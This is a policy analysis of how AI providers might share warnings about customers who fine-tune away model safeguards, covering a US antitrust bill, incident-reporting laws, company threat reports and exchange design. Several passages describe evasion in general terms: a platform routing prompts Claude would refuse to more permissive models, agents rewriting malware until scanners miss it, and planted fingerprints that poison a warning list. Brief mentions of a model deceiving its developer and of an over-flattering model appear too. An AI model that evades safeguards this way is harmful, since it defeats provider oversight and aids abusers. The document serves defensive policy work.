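A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would create a separate exemption for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides leading it in the House. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about a "covered" AI security risk without violating antitrust law. A risk is covered if AI has the potential to do one of six things:

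1. Fall into the hands of a "covered nation" through theft, distillation or secret development, in a way that seriously threatens national security. The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health and safety.
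4. Substantially reduce the ability of developers, users, auditors or governments to monitor, control or shut down the AI.
5. Improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. Be vulnerable to unauthorised access or use that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation.

The sixth item is the closest to malicious fine-tuning, because the bill's definition of unauthorised access includes compromising a model's integrity through manipulated data. But such a compromise counts only if it could lead to one of the other listed harms or serves a covered nation, so whether the bill would protect A's warning depends on what Norwell wanted its model to do.

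**Bioweapons.** If the 100 examples concern making a pathogen more contagious, A's warning would very likely qualify, because biological weapons are on the list. A defendant could still argue about the word "substantially", because providers mostly offer tuning on older models, and a model with little biological knowledge may not help anyone much even after its refusals are gone. When A sends the warning, it should record its reasons for thinking the danger was real.

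**Fraud.** If the examples teach a model to impersonate a bank, the warning probably wouldn't qualify, because fraud isn't on the list and cheating a bank's customers doesn't disrupt the bank's systems. It could qualify if the model writes malware good enough to count as an offensive cyber weapon. It could also qualify if Norwell is working for the North Korean government, which would bring the case under the sixth item whatever the examples teach. But A often won't know who is behind an account when it has to decide whether to send a warning.

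A warning about harassment, such as a fine-tuning job whose examples teach a model to write threats to a former partner, wouldn't qualify unless a covered nation was behind the job. The harm to the victim could be terrible, but it isn't the kind of risk the bill addresses.

A could argue that all three cases fall under the fourth item, because training away refusals reduces a developer's ability to control its model. The item's mention of "malicious activity" supports this argument, but the rest of its wording is about people losing the power to watch or stop an AI system, and A can still delete a tuned model that it hosts. The argument is more plausible if the customer has downloaded the tuned model from a service such as Tinker, because nobody else can then switch it off.

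Leaving warnings about fraud or harassment out of the bill wouldn't make them illegal, since the cement and credit cases would still apply. But an exchange would have to handle protected and unprotected warnings differently or accept the old legal uncertainty for both. A cautious lawyer might approve a warning about pathogens within an hour and hold one about fraud for a week.

### What companies would have to prove

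Even for a covered risk, the exemption is only a defence. If a customer sues, A must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve another purpose. A warning about a start-up that competes with A would attract suspicion, so A should keep its sales staff out of the decision to send it and record who made that decision.

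To claim the exemption, B must use the information only for AI security and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already restricts members to safety and security uses, so its members would already partly meet these conditions.

The bill doesn't allow companies to use information sharing as cover for a boycott, price-fixing or dividing up a market. Its list of forbidden conduct resembles the one in the 2015 Act, but leaves out exchanging customer lists. A could therefore share a list of banned customers with a little more confidence, provided each one involved a covered risk.

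It is unclear whether the bill allows joint bans. A second part of the bill lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, training or "use" of AI to reduce a covered risk, if they first notify the DOJ in writing. The exclusion for boycotts refers only to the exchange of information, not to these agreements. Providers might therefore argue that a joint refusal to train models for a suspected bioweapons developer is a lawful limit on use. The sponsors don't seem to have intended this. Their summary, Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal and makes no exception for agreements with notice. Providers would take a considerable risk by relying on this argument before a court had considered it.

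The DOJ could also ask a court to stop an exchange if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if their actions are reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Circulating working attack datasets to too many recipients might increase those risks.

The bill offers narrower protection than the 2015 Act because it deals only with antitrust. If A wrongly told B that Norwell was developing weapons, the bill wouldn't stop Norwell from suing for defamation or breach of contract, or its owner from complaining about a breach of privacy. Providers would need both laws to cover AI risks and other kinds of lawsuit, and even then nerve-agent cases would have little protection beyond antitrust.

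### The attempt to use the defence bill

Supporters first tried to attach the exemption to Congress's annual defence bill. Latta proposed a version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It had the same general design as the July bill, with some relevant differences.

The June text counted effects on "national economic security" when deciding whether a disruption of critical infrastructure was serious enough. The July bill dropped those words, so a warning about large-scale financial fraud would have been slightly more likely to qualify for protection under the June text. The June text also required companies to notify both the DOJ and the FTC before coordinating a delay, and it let either agency remove the protection by determining that the companies weren't acting in good faith. Under the July bill, companies notify only the DOJ,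 and disputes about good faith go to court. This gives providers more certainty, but it removes a check that might have reassured the exemption's critics.

Earlier in the year, supporters in the Senate had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, as Gold reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The exemption apparently didn't survive later negotiations, and by early December there was no sign that Congress had passed it, either in the defence bill or on its own.

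### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that lawyers are blocking conversations that would make everyone safer. Suppose the reviewer who read Norwell's file knows a reviewer at B and wants to call. Schnabel and Crane write that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to approve that kind of direct contact, and that busy researchers may not bother to ask. The problem is worse for start-ups, which can't afford long legal reviews. Schnabel and Crane cite a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams would allow little contact between ordinary employees of competing AI companies.

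They think guidance from the agencies would help but wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or settle claims under state law. They point out that the 2014 statement left enough doubt that Congress still had to pass the 2015 Act 20 months later. The bill's supporters include Google, the Software & Information Industry Association and the healthcare industry's information-sharing centre, Health-ISAC.

There is good evidence, including the Frontier Model Forum's testimony to Congress, that companies worry about antitrust. It is less clear how much sharing this worry prevents. Some of the evidence is off-the-record comments from employees, and a company that doesn't want to help its competitors may use antitrust as an excuse. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. They aren't neutral, because they developed an earlier version of the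 proposal through the Law Reform Institute.

Other lawyers think companies already have more freedom than they use. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, of the law firm V&E, argues that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with differing degrees of protection and oversight. Six large competitors have used the forum's channel since 2025 without a special exemption for AI, which supports Miller's view to some extent.

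### The case against, and the September lawsuit

Most of the opposition is to a much bigger request that AI companies made during 2026, for permission to slow down the development of advanced models together. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly threatens competition far more than a warning about a customer does. The July bill covers both, so it also faces the objections to a slowdown.

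The Trump administration described the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking an exemption that would let them agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

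Some officials have been wary of information-sharing as well as slowdowns. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, said he didn't want companies to break the law on matters including "information-sharing and collaboration." Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that his team was considering how to balance this concern with a strong American AI industry. He wasn't objecting to security warnings in particular, but his remark is unlikely to reassure a provider's lawyers.

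A lawsuit soon gave them another reason for caution. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs, who are also suing on behalf of other customers, want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Paid subscribers allegedly lost out, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

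*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs relied on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

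The lawsuit shows how a plaintiff can use a company's request for legal clarity against it, though the suit's claims are only allegations and don't concern threat intelligence. A company would be safer asking the DOJ for a business review letter before an exchange starts than announcing that it needs legal protection and then sharing without it.

Antitrust specialists gave more measured answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful, including quick replies to requests for business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can fix a bad law. At least one would accept an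 exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers are a poor measure of respondents' views on sharing hashes and attack methods. Respondents who believe existing law can handle a joint slowdown would probably be even more comfortable with providers sharing warnings.

Congress could improve the bill's chances by passing the exemption for exchanging information and leaving coordinated delays for another law. Most of the published objections would no longer apply, and providers would still get the protection a fine-tuning exchange needs. The exemption would be even more useful if it named the deliberate removal of a model's safeguards as a covered risk, whatever the customer wanted to do with the model.

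### European competition law

A would need separate legal advice about sharing in Europe, because a US exemption has no effect there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Europe's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, which suggests that she wouldn't readily accept safety as a reason for competing less.

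In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's highest court considered a Spanish register that lets lenders look up borrowers' debts. It held that such a register doesn't generally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another through it, and all lenders can use it on fair terms.

A fine-tuning exchange would have trouble meeting the first two conditions because a few large companies dominate the market and a warning that mentions the base model often reveals who sent it. Failing a condition wouldn't make the exchange illegal, but the providers would have to show more carefully that it didn't reduce competition. They could easily meet the condition on fair access by admitting any company that sells fine-tuning and can keep the information secure. An exchange open only to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would be harder to defend.

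## What published threat reports and mandatory incident reports contain

So far, provider B has learned about Norwell only from provider A's private warnings. B could also learn about the case from a public threat report, if A published one, or from a government agency, if the law required A to report it. Neither route currently provides much information about malicious fine-tuning, because the threat reports that AI companies publish describe other kinds of misuse, and most legal duties to report begin only after someone has been harmed.

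### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that an event has met set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it, and the affected company's own staff do most of this work.

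One case can involve information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Provider A shares information when it sends provider B the hashes of Norwell's 100 harmful examples. If Norwell's tuned model later helps someone poison people, a company may have to file an incident report. Switching the model off and looking for other copies is incident response. As a real example of incident response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become too flattering.

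The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules under which sharing information triggers a duty to report. Suppose a law gave companies 72 hours to report from the moment they had reason to suspect an incident. A's warning to B would be written proof of when A became suspicious, and it might start B's 72 hours too. A's lawyers would have a reason to hold the warning back until A had finished investigating, by which time Norwell could have a tuned model from B. The forum keeps its own channel separate from such duties, and stated in slides for a government workshop in May that it isn't involved in mandatory incident reporting.

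If companies discuss near misses only among themselves, regulators can't tell whether malicious fine-tuning is becoming more common or whether providers are getting better at stopping it. The forum could reduce this problem by publishing yearly totals that don't identify any company or case.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI's recent threat reports are mostly about propaganda. Three that it published between June and October 2026 describe five groups of ChatGPT accounts, all used for covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two groups, probably in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a group that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel. The newest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. According to Bot Mutiny's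 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians ran a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented persona, and the Iranians placed almost 100 articles under false names.

Anthropic and Google cover a wider range of attackers. The table compares what each company's report gives to someone defending another service.

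| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | The Social Research Center (Russian front) and an Iranian group | A code for most groups, and often the company or agency behind them; no names in the biology cases | Known hacking groups, such as APT42 from Iran |
| Technique | Fake journalists and a fake think tank | Detailed accounts, often step by step | What each group used Gemini for |
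| Details to search for | Names of the front and its persona | Web domains, internet addresses and app names in some cases | Behaviour of malware such as HONESTCUE |
| Number of accounts | Two clusters | From one to several thousand, in many cases | Google disabled "assets", with no count for each group |
| Date of detection | Some activity dates from May 2026 | The month in some cases, a broader period in others | Mostly the last quarter of 2025 |
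| Whom the company told | "Relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny | Authorities, other AI companies or app stores, depending on the case | Industry, in general terms |

As the Pyramid of Pain suggests, descriptions of techniques are probably the most useful part of these reports for another provider. Names are useful too, but they can implicate innocent people. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the fake centre's employees in Latin America did not know they were working for a Russian operation. A provider that banned everyone connected with the centre would have punished people doing honest research.

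The Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report draws on misuse of Gemini, the group's own research and investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that helps companies after a break-in. A newer report, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence*, also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. Mandiant could therefore find a maliciously tuned model that its hosting provider had missed.

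Microsoft's reports can complement those of other AI companies. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware, which it named CaptiveCrunch. In September, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used the same method against hotel guests and relied on Claude at every stage of its operations. Microsoft's account helps defenders recognise the attack. Other AI companies can use Anthropic's to identify customers who are preparing one.

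None of the cases in OpenAI's three reports concerns its fine-tuning service. Anthropic refers to fine-tuning only when it explains how Chinese companies trained their own models on Claude's outputs. In its February report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions supervised fine-tuning to explain how distillation works. The absence of such cases is slightly more informative for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI has sold fine-tuning for years. But it is still weak evidence of how often customers train models to write malware, because a report on propaganda wouldn't normally cover them.

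### Using a published case on the same day

One of Anthropic's cases shows how much another provider can do with a public report. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired people for video calls, and a smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to send. An image model made pictures for the profiles.

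Anthropic published the studio's web domains, the internet address of a server that carried its traffic, the address of its main backend, the technical names of two apps, and ten of the brands. On the day the report came out, B could have searched its customer records for the domains and its traffic logs for the internet address. It could also have searched stored training files for the brand names, which might have appeared there if the studio had fine-tuned a model on old conversations.

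Anthropic observed the internet address in April and published it in September, so by then it was more useful for searching B's old traffic than for deciding whom to block.

B couldn't have built a filter for the scam from the report. Anthropic described the studio's instructions to Claude but didn't publish them in full, and they looked like those for an ordinary companion app. No single conversation showed the deception or the charges to users. A filter trained on those conversations would probably have flagged honest companion apps too. The report also lacked the customer's payment details, which B could have compared with its own records.

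Anthropic gave some companies more information than it published. It gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got through app-store review, and it notified the AI companies whose models the studio was using. If the studio had moved to B only after Anthropic banned it, Anthropic would have had no reason to contact B. B would have received only the public list, more than four months after the activity.

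Publishing indicators also warns the attacker. The Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrite it until they didn't. An attacker with a similar system could check public reports every day and replace any indicators that appeared in them. If A published the Norwell case, it should describe the method in general terms and keep the hashes for a private channel. A public list of hashes would still help providers search their old records, since the attacker can't change those.

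### What a private tip can achieve

A tip from one AI company has already exposed an abuser on another's service. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after earlier abuse and seemed to be running a coordinated campaign in Kenya. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it.

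Anthropic placed the campaign in the lowest of six categories for reach and found no sign that it had influenced real people. But the case is better evidence for sharing than a count of warnings sent, because a named company acted on a tip and found something. Anthropic doesn't report how many other tips it received or how many turned up nothing.

In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm. It banned the accounts and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator still regained access within days, and within weeks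 was using new accounts and identities.

The platform's developer also changed the software so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Before releasing the change, the developer ran a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. This is one of the clearest published examples of someone systematically looking for the provider with the weakest safeguards. A developer could probably write similar software to submit a training file to one fine-tuning service after another until one accepted it.

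Outsiders can't easily judge how often companies share private tips. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* states that the company shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", which leaves the decision to Anthropic. In October 2025, OpenAI described a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models. Such cases give companies good reason to warn one another, but a reader can't tell whether the other companies received a warning.

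### Whether A has to report Norwell

Suppose A rejects Norwell's job and confirms that the owner meant to cause harm, but nobody has been hurt. Several laws require AI companies to report incidents, and this case tests whether those laws cover attempts.

**California.** SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

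- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their unauthorised modification or theft, if it results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

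A doesn't have to report Norwell under this law. Only the last item can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it concerns deception by a model, not by a customer.

**New York's RAISE Act** gives developers 72 hours to report and is due to take effect in January 2027. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025, when it would have required developers to report "safety incidents" to the state attorney general. That version covered some near misses, including a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event clearly showed a greater risk of severe harm. If Norwell had got a file about nerve agents past all of A's checks, A might have had to report it. Later amendments moved oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and brought the law much closer to California's, so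 the final law probably doesn't cover Norwell.

**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An attempt that A stops doesn't lead to any of these.

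Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, details that B would find very useful if it could see them.

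China's 2023 rules come closest to covering Norwell. According to the Future of Life Institute, they require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and report users' misuse to the authorities. The customer's conduct would be enough for A to report, even if no one had been harmed. But the rules are also a tool of censorship, so they are a poor model for a democratic country that wants its reporting rules to cover attempts.

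| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Covers Norwell before any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
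| China's 2023 rules | No fixed number of days | Government authorities | Probably |

The answers could change if B tuned the model and someone used it to poison one person. In Europe, a single death can require a report, even if the model contributed only indirectly. California's law is harder to apply. Fine-tuning modifies a model's weights, but B had sold Norwell the right to do that. A prosecutor could argue that B authorised a support chatbot, not a poisoning guide. B could reply that low-rank adaptation trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves them unchanged. If B won that argument, it would probably not have to report the death in California.

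Some sellers of fine-tuning aren't covered, because the American and European reporting duties apply mainly to the company that developed the model. If Norwell had tuned Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's service, any duty to report would probably have belonged to Anthropic, which might not have known about the job. Some of the older models available for fine-tuning may also fall below the computing threshold, though developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

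### Whether reports reach competitors

Even a report that A had to file wouldn't reach B in time. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services can pass them to other parts of government, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. B might learn from the summary that malicious fine-tuning had happened, but couldn't use it to recognise Norwell. The EU's AI Office must also protect companies' confidential information, and neither it nor the American agencies have a duty to warn other providers.

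The EU code helps information move between a seller and a developer. Companies that sign it must give downstream developers, users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. Amazon could use such a channel to tell Anthropic that someone had misused a tuned copy of Claude, but other sellers of fine-tuning still wouldn't know about the problem.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked for lessons about harm caused by AI systems and excluded attacks on those systems. Malicious fine-tuning has elements of both, because the customer attacks the model's safeguards in order to harm someone else. The lessons should mostly still apply, but reports of malicious fine-tuning need more secrecy than reports of accidents.

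Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, and they greatly outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Norwell's rejected job is a near miss, so laws that require reports only after harm occurs exclude the kind of case providers could learn the most from.

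If a law covered every suspected attempt, the regulator would receive mostly false alarms, because nearly all automatic flags are wrong. It would be more sensible to collect only cases that a person had reviewed.

The wording of a reporting duty also matters, because companies look for gaps. Some American states didn't require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A law on fine-tuning could create a similar gap if it covered only tuned models that a provider had "deployed", because a provider that let customers download their models could argue that it had never deployed them.

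In these industries, one reporting system rarely serves every purpose, because regulators need reports to hold companies responsible, but companies are less candid when a report can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found that mandatory systems usually cover severe harm, while voluntary ones are better at collecting near misses. Mandatory reports can still prevent harm. When states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

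The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and other aviation workers report hazards and mistakes. NASA runs the system because the agency doesn't regulate airlines. It removes details that identify the people involved, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, some with information that regulators couldn't get elsewhere.

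A fine-tuning version could work in much the same way. A would send its record on Norwell to a body with no power to fine it, and that body would remove A's name and pass the method and hashes to every company that sells fine-tuning. The body should also accept reports from model developers, because they may know things the seller doesn't. In aviation, for example, air traffic staff file only 7% of the reports on aircraft hitting wildlife, but they add details to another 7% filed by others.

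However, when American railways copied the aviation system, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as cooperative as airlines, since they compete fiercely and are often reluctant to share technical information. Low participation would also do more damage in fine-tuning than in rail, where a company that stays out mainly withholds its own experience. A fine-tuning provider that stays out also gives customers rejected by other providers somewhere to go.

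Congress could avoid this by requiring companies to report near misses and protecting them from punishment for the ones they report. Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems are usually voluntary but don't have to be, and that safety researchers agree they shouldn't be punitive. A provider would still face penalties for failing to report or for breaking other laws, but it would have no reason to hide an attack it had stopped.

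## Acting on a shared warning, and how much sharing can prevent

Suppose provider B receives A's record on 1 December. A week later, Norwell's owner applies to B as Norwell Analytics, with the 100 harmful examples reworded. The warning prevents nothing unless B recognises the customer or the data. If A was wrong, B can harm an honest company by acting on the warning.

### From warning to decision

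B first checks who sent the record and how old its evidence is. The exchange's server can confirm that the record came from A's account, but an intruder might control that account, so B should phone its contact at A about anything surprising, such as a warning that points to one of B's largest customers. The evidence may also be much older than the record. A payment card that A saw last week is a good lead, but a network address from last spring probably belongs to someone else by now.

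B then searches its own records, including past jobs and tuned models that are still running. The old records can matter most. One company that had just joined Lantern, the programme for warnings about child sexual exploitation, compared past signals with recent high-risk activity on its platform and found several users discussing the abuse of their own children, according to the Tech Coalition. A's hashes match nothing in Norwell Analytics' file because it has been reworded, but A's record also describes the method, so B runs a classifier over each example in recent customer-support files. The classifier flags 60 of the 1,000 examples that Norwell Analytics uploaded.

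Next, B gathers its own evidence. A reviewer reads the 60 examples, finds most of the other 40 nearby, and compares the file with what the customer said it was for. B should be able to defend its decision even if A withdrew the warning the next day. This also helps B show, under antitrust law, that it decided independently. B's response should depend on what the reviewer finds.

| What B finds | Reasonable response |
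|---|---|
| A payment card matches, but the file looks harmless | Closer review: run the job and test the finished model more thoroughly than usual |
| Some examples look harmful, and nobody has read them yet | Delay: hold the job for up to two working days |
| The examples are harmful, but the customer has a plausible explanation | Limits: train without those examples, don't allow downloads, and monitor the prompts |
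| The examples are harmful, and the explanation is false or missing | Refusal, with a right of appeal |

Finally, B should tell A whether the warning was right, wrong or matched nothing, because A will overestimate its accuracy if it hears only about successes. B's reply can also add evidence. Meta once used Lantern to send Snap details of Nigerian accounts used to blackmail people with sexual images. The two companies discussed the case on a call, Snap contributed its own findings, and at least one other company used the resulting information to recognise suspicious activity on its platform.

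Companies don't always reply. Lantern counts a member as engaged if it regularly contributes signals, feedback or results. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 12 companies met that standard in 2024 and 23 of 31 did in 2025, which means about a quarter did not.

### Several warnings from one source

A second flag can greatly strengthen the evidence that a customer is malicious, but only if the provider reached it independently. Suppose B refuses Norwell Analytics mainly because of A's record and then sends out its own warning. Provider C now has two warnings about the same owner and may think two companies found the abuse separately. If C also refuses the owner and reports this, A will see two confirmations of a judgement that only A made.

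Antivirus companies have had this problem for years. Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, published by the security company Kaspersky, describes an experiment with 20 harmless files. Kaspersky made its own product falsely flag ten of them as malicious, then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many companies' scanners. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky acknowledged that some had probably independently judged the files suspicious. Several companies flagged only one or two of the files, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post from Kaspersky's competitor ESET.

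Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had tried something similar. It sent modified but harmless files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files anyway. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web's own product never had.

Copying also happens outside experiments. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites a study that scanned 14,000 malware samples every day for over a year. By looking at which products changed their verdicts at similar times, the researchers found five groups of closely related products and concluded that copying was widespread.

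One remedy is to count sources instead of warnings. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that names malware by combining many products' verdicts, treats products with known ties as a single vote. A fine-tuning exchange could do this more precisely because it can record where each warning began. When B finds Norwell's data with A's help, it should attach a sighting to A's record instead of creating a new one, so that C sees one finding and one match. B should also say if it had caught the file before reading A's record.

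### False and planted warnings

A mistaken warning can spread the same way as a correct one, and someone might plant one on purpose. In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had tricked competitors' products into flagging good files. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms at several companies. The leading antivirus firms met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to work out a response, and Kaspersky said in 2015 that it was still unclear who was responsible. The episode shows that someone can plant false entries without belonging to an exchange.

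An outsider could do this to a fine-tuning exchange by uploading a file to A and letting A catch it. Suppose the attacker takes 100 conversations from a popular public dataset, each 200 words long, and adds a ten-word harmful sentence to the end of each. A's reviewer correctly marks all 100 as harmful, and A shares their MinHash fingerprints. Each altered conversation is about 0.95 similar to the original, so the fingerprints will also match the file of every honest customer who trains on that dataset. Exact hashes of the altered conversations wouldn't match the originals.

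Dr.Web's chief executive described checking each new sample against files known to be good, and the same defence would work here. The exchange could keep copies of the most popular public datasets and reject any fingerprint that matches them. It couldn't do this for private data, so some bad entries would get through. If a match only leads to a review, a bad entry wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't close a customer's account. When an entry proves false, the exchange should correct it and check everything else from the same source.

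The exchange could also repeat Kaspersky's experiment with its members' consent. It would add hashes of harmless examples to the list, upload those examples to each provider through a test account, and see which providers refused the fine-tuning job. A provider that refused would be following the list without reading the files.

### A calculation with four providers

Suppose an attacker tries four providers in turn, and each has a 50% chance of detecting the attempt, which is close to the 56% that Egler and colleagues' auditing agent achieved. Without sharing, the attacker fails only if all four providers detect the attempt, which has a probability of 0.5^4, or about 6%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 94% of the time.

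With sharing, the first provider to detect the attacker warns the others. Suppose a warned provider recognises the attacker 60% of the time and otherwise has its usual 50% chance of detection. Its total chance of stopping the attempt is:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The attacker now fails only if the first provider detects the attempt without help and the three warned providers all stop it:

0.5 × 0.8^3 = 0.256

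The attacker therefore succeeds about 74% of the time. The table shows other recognition rates.

| Chance that a warned provider recognises the attacker | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 94% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |

Sharing can't reduce the attacker's success rate below 50% because nobody can warn the first provider. If that provider misses the attack, the attacker has a tuned model before any warning exists. Only better detection lowers this limit. If each provider detected 80% of attempts and shared nothing, the attacker would succeed 59% of the time, about the same as with 50% detection and nearly perfect sharing. With 80% detection and 60% recognition, the success rate would fall to 38%.

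The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of them favour sharing:

- **The attacker waits for each answer.** Someone who uploads the file to all four providers at once leaves no time for a warning, and the success rate returns to 94%.
- **Every warning arrives before the next attempt.** If half of them came too late, a recognition rate of 60% would be worth only 30%.
- **All four providers belong to the exchange and act on its warnings.**
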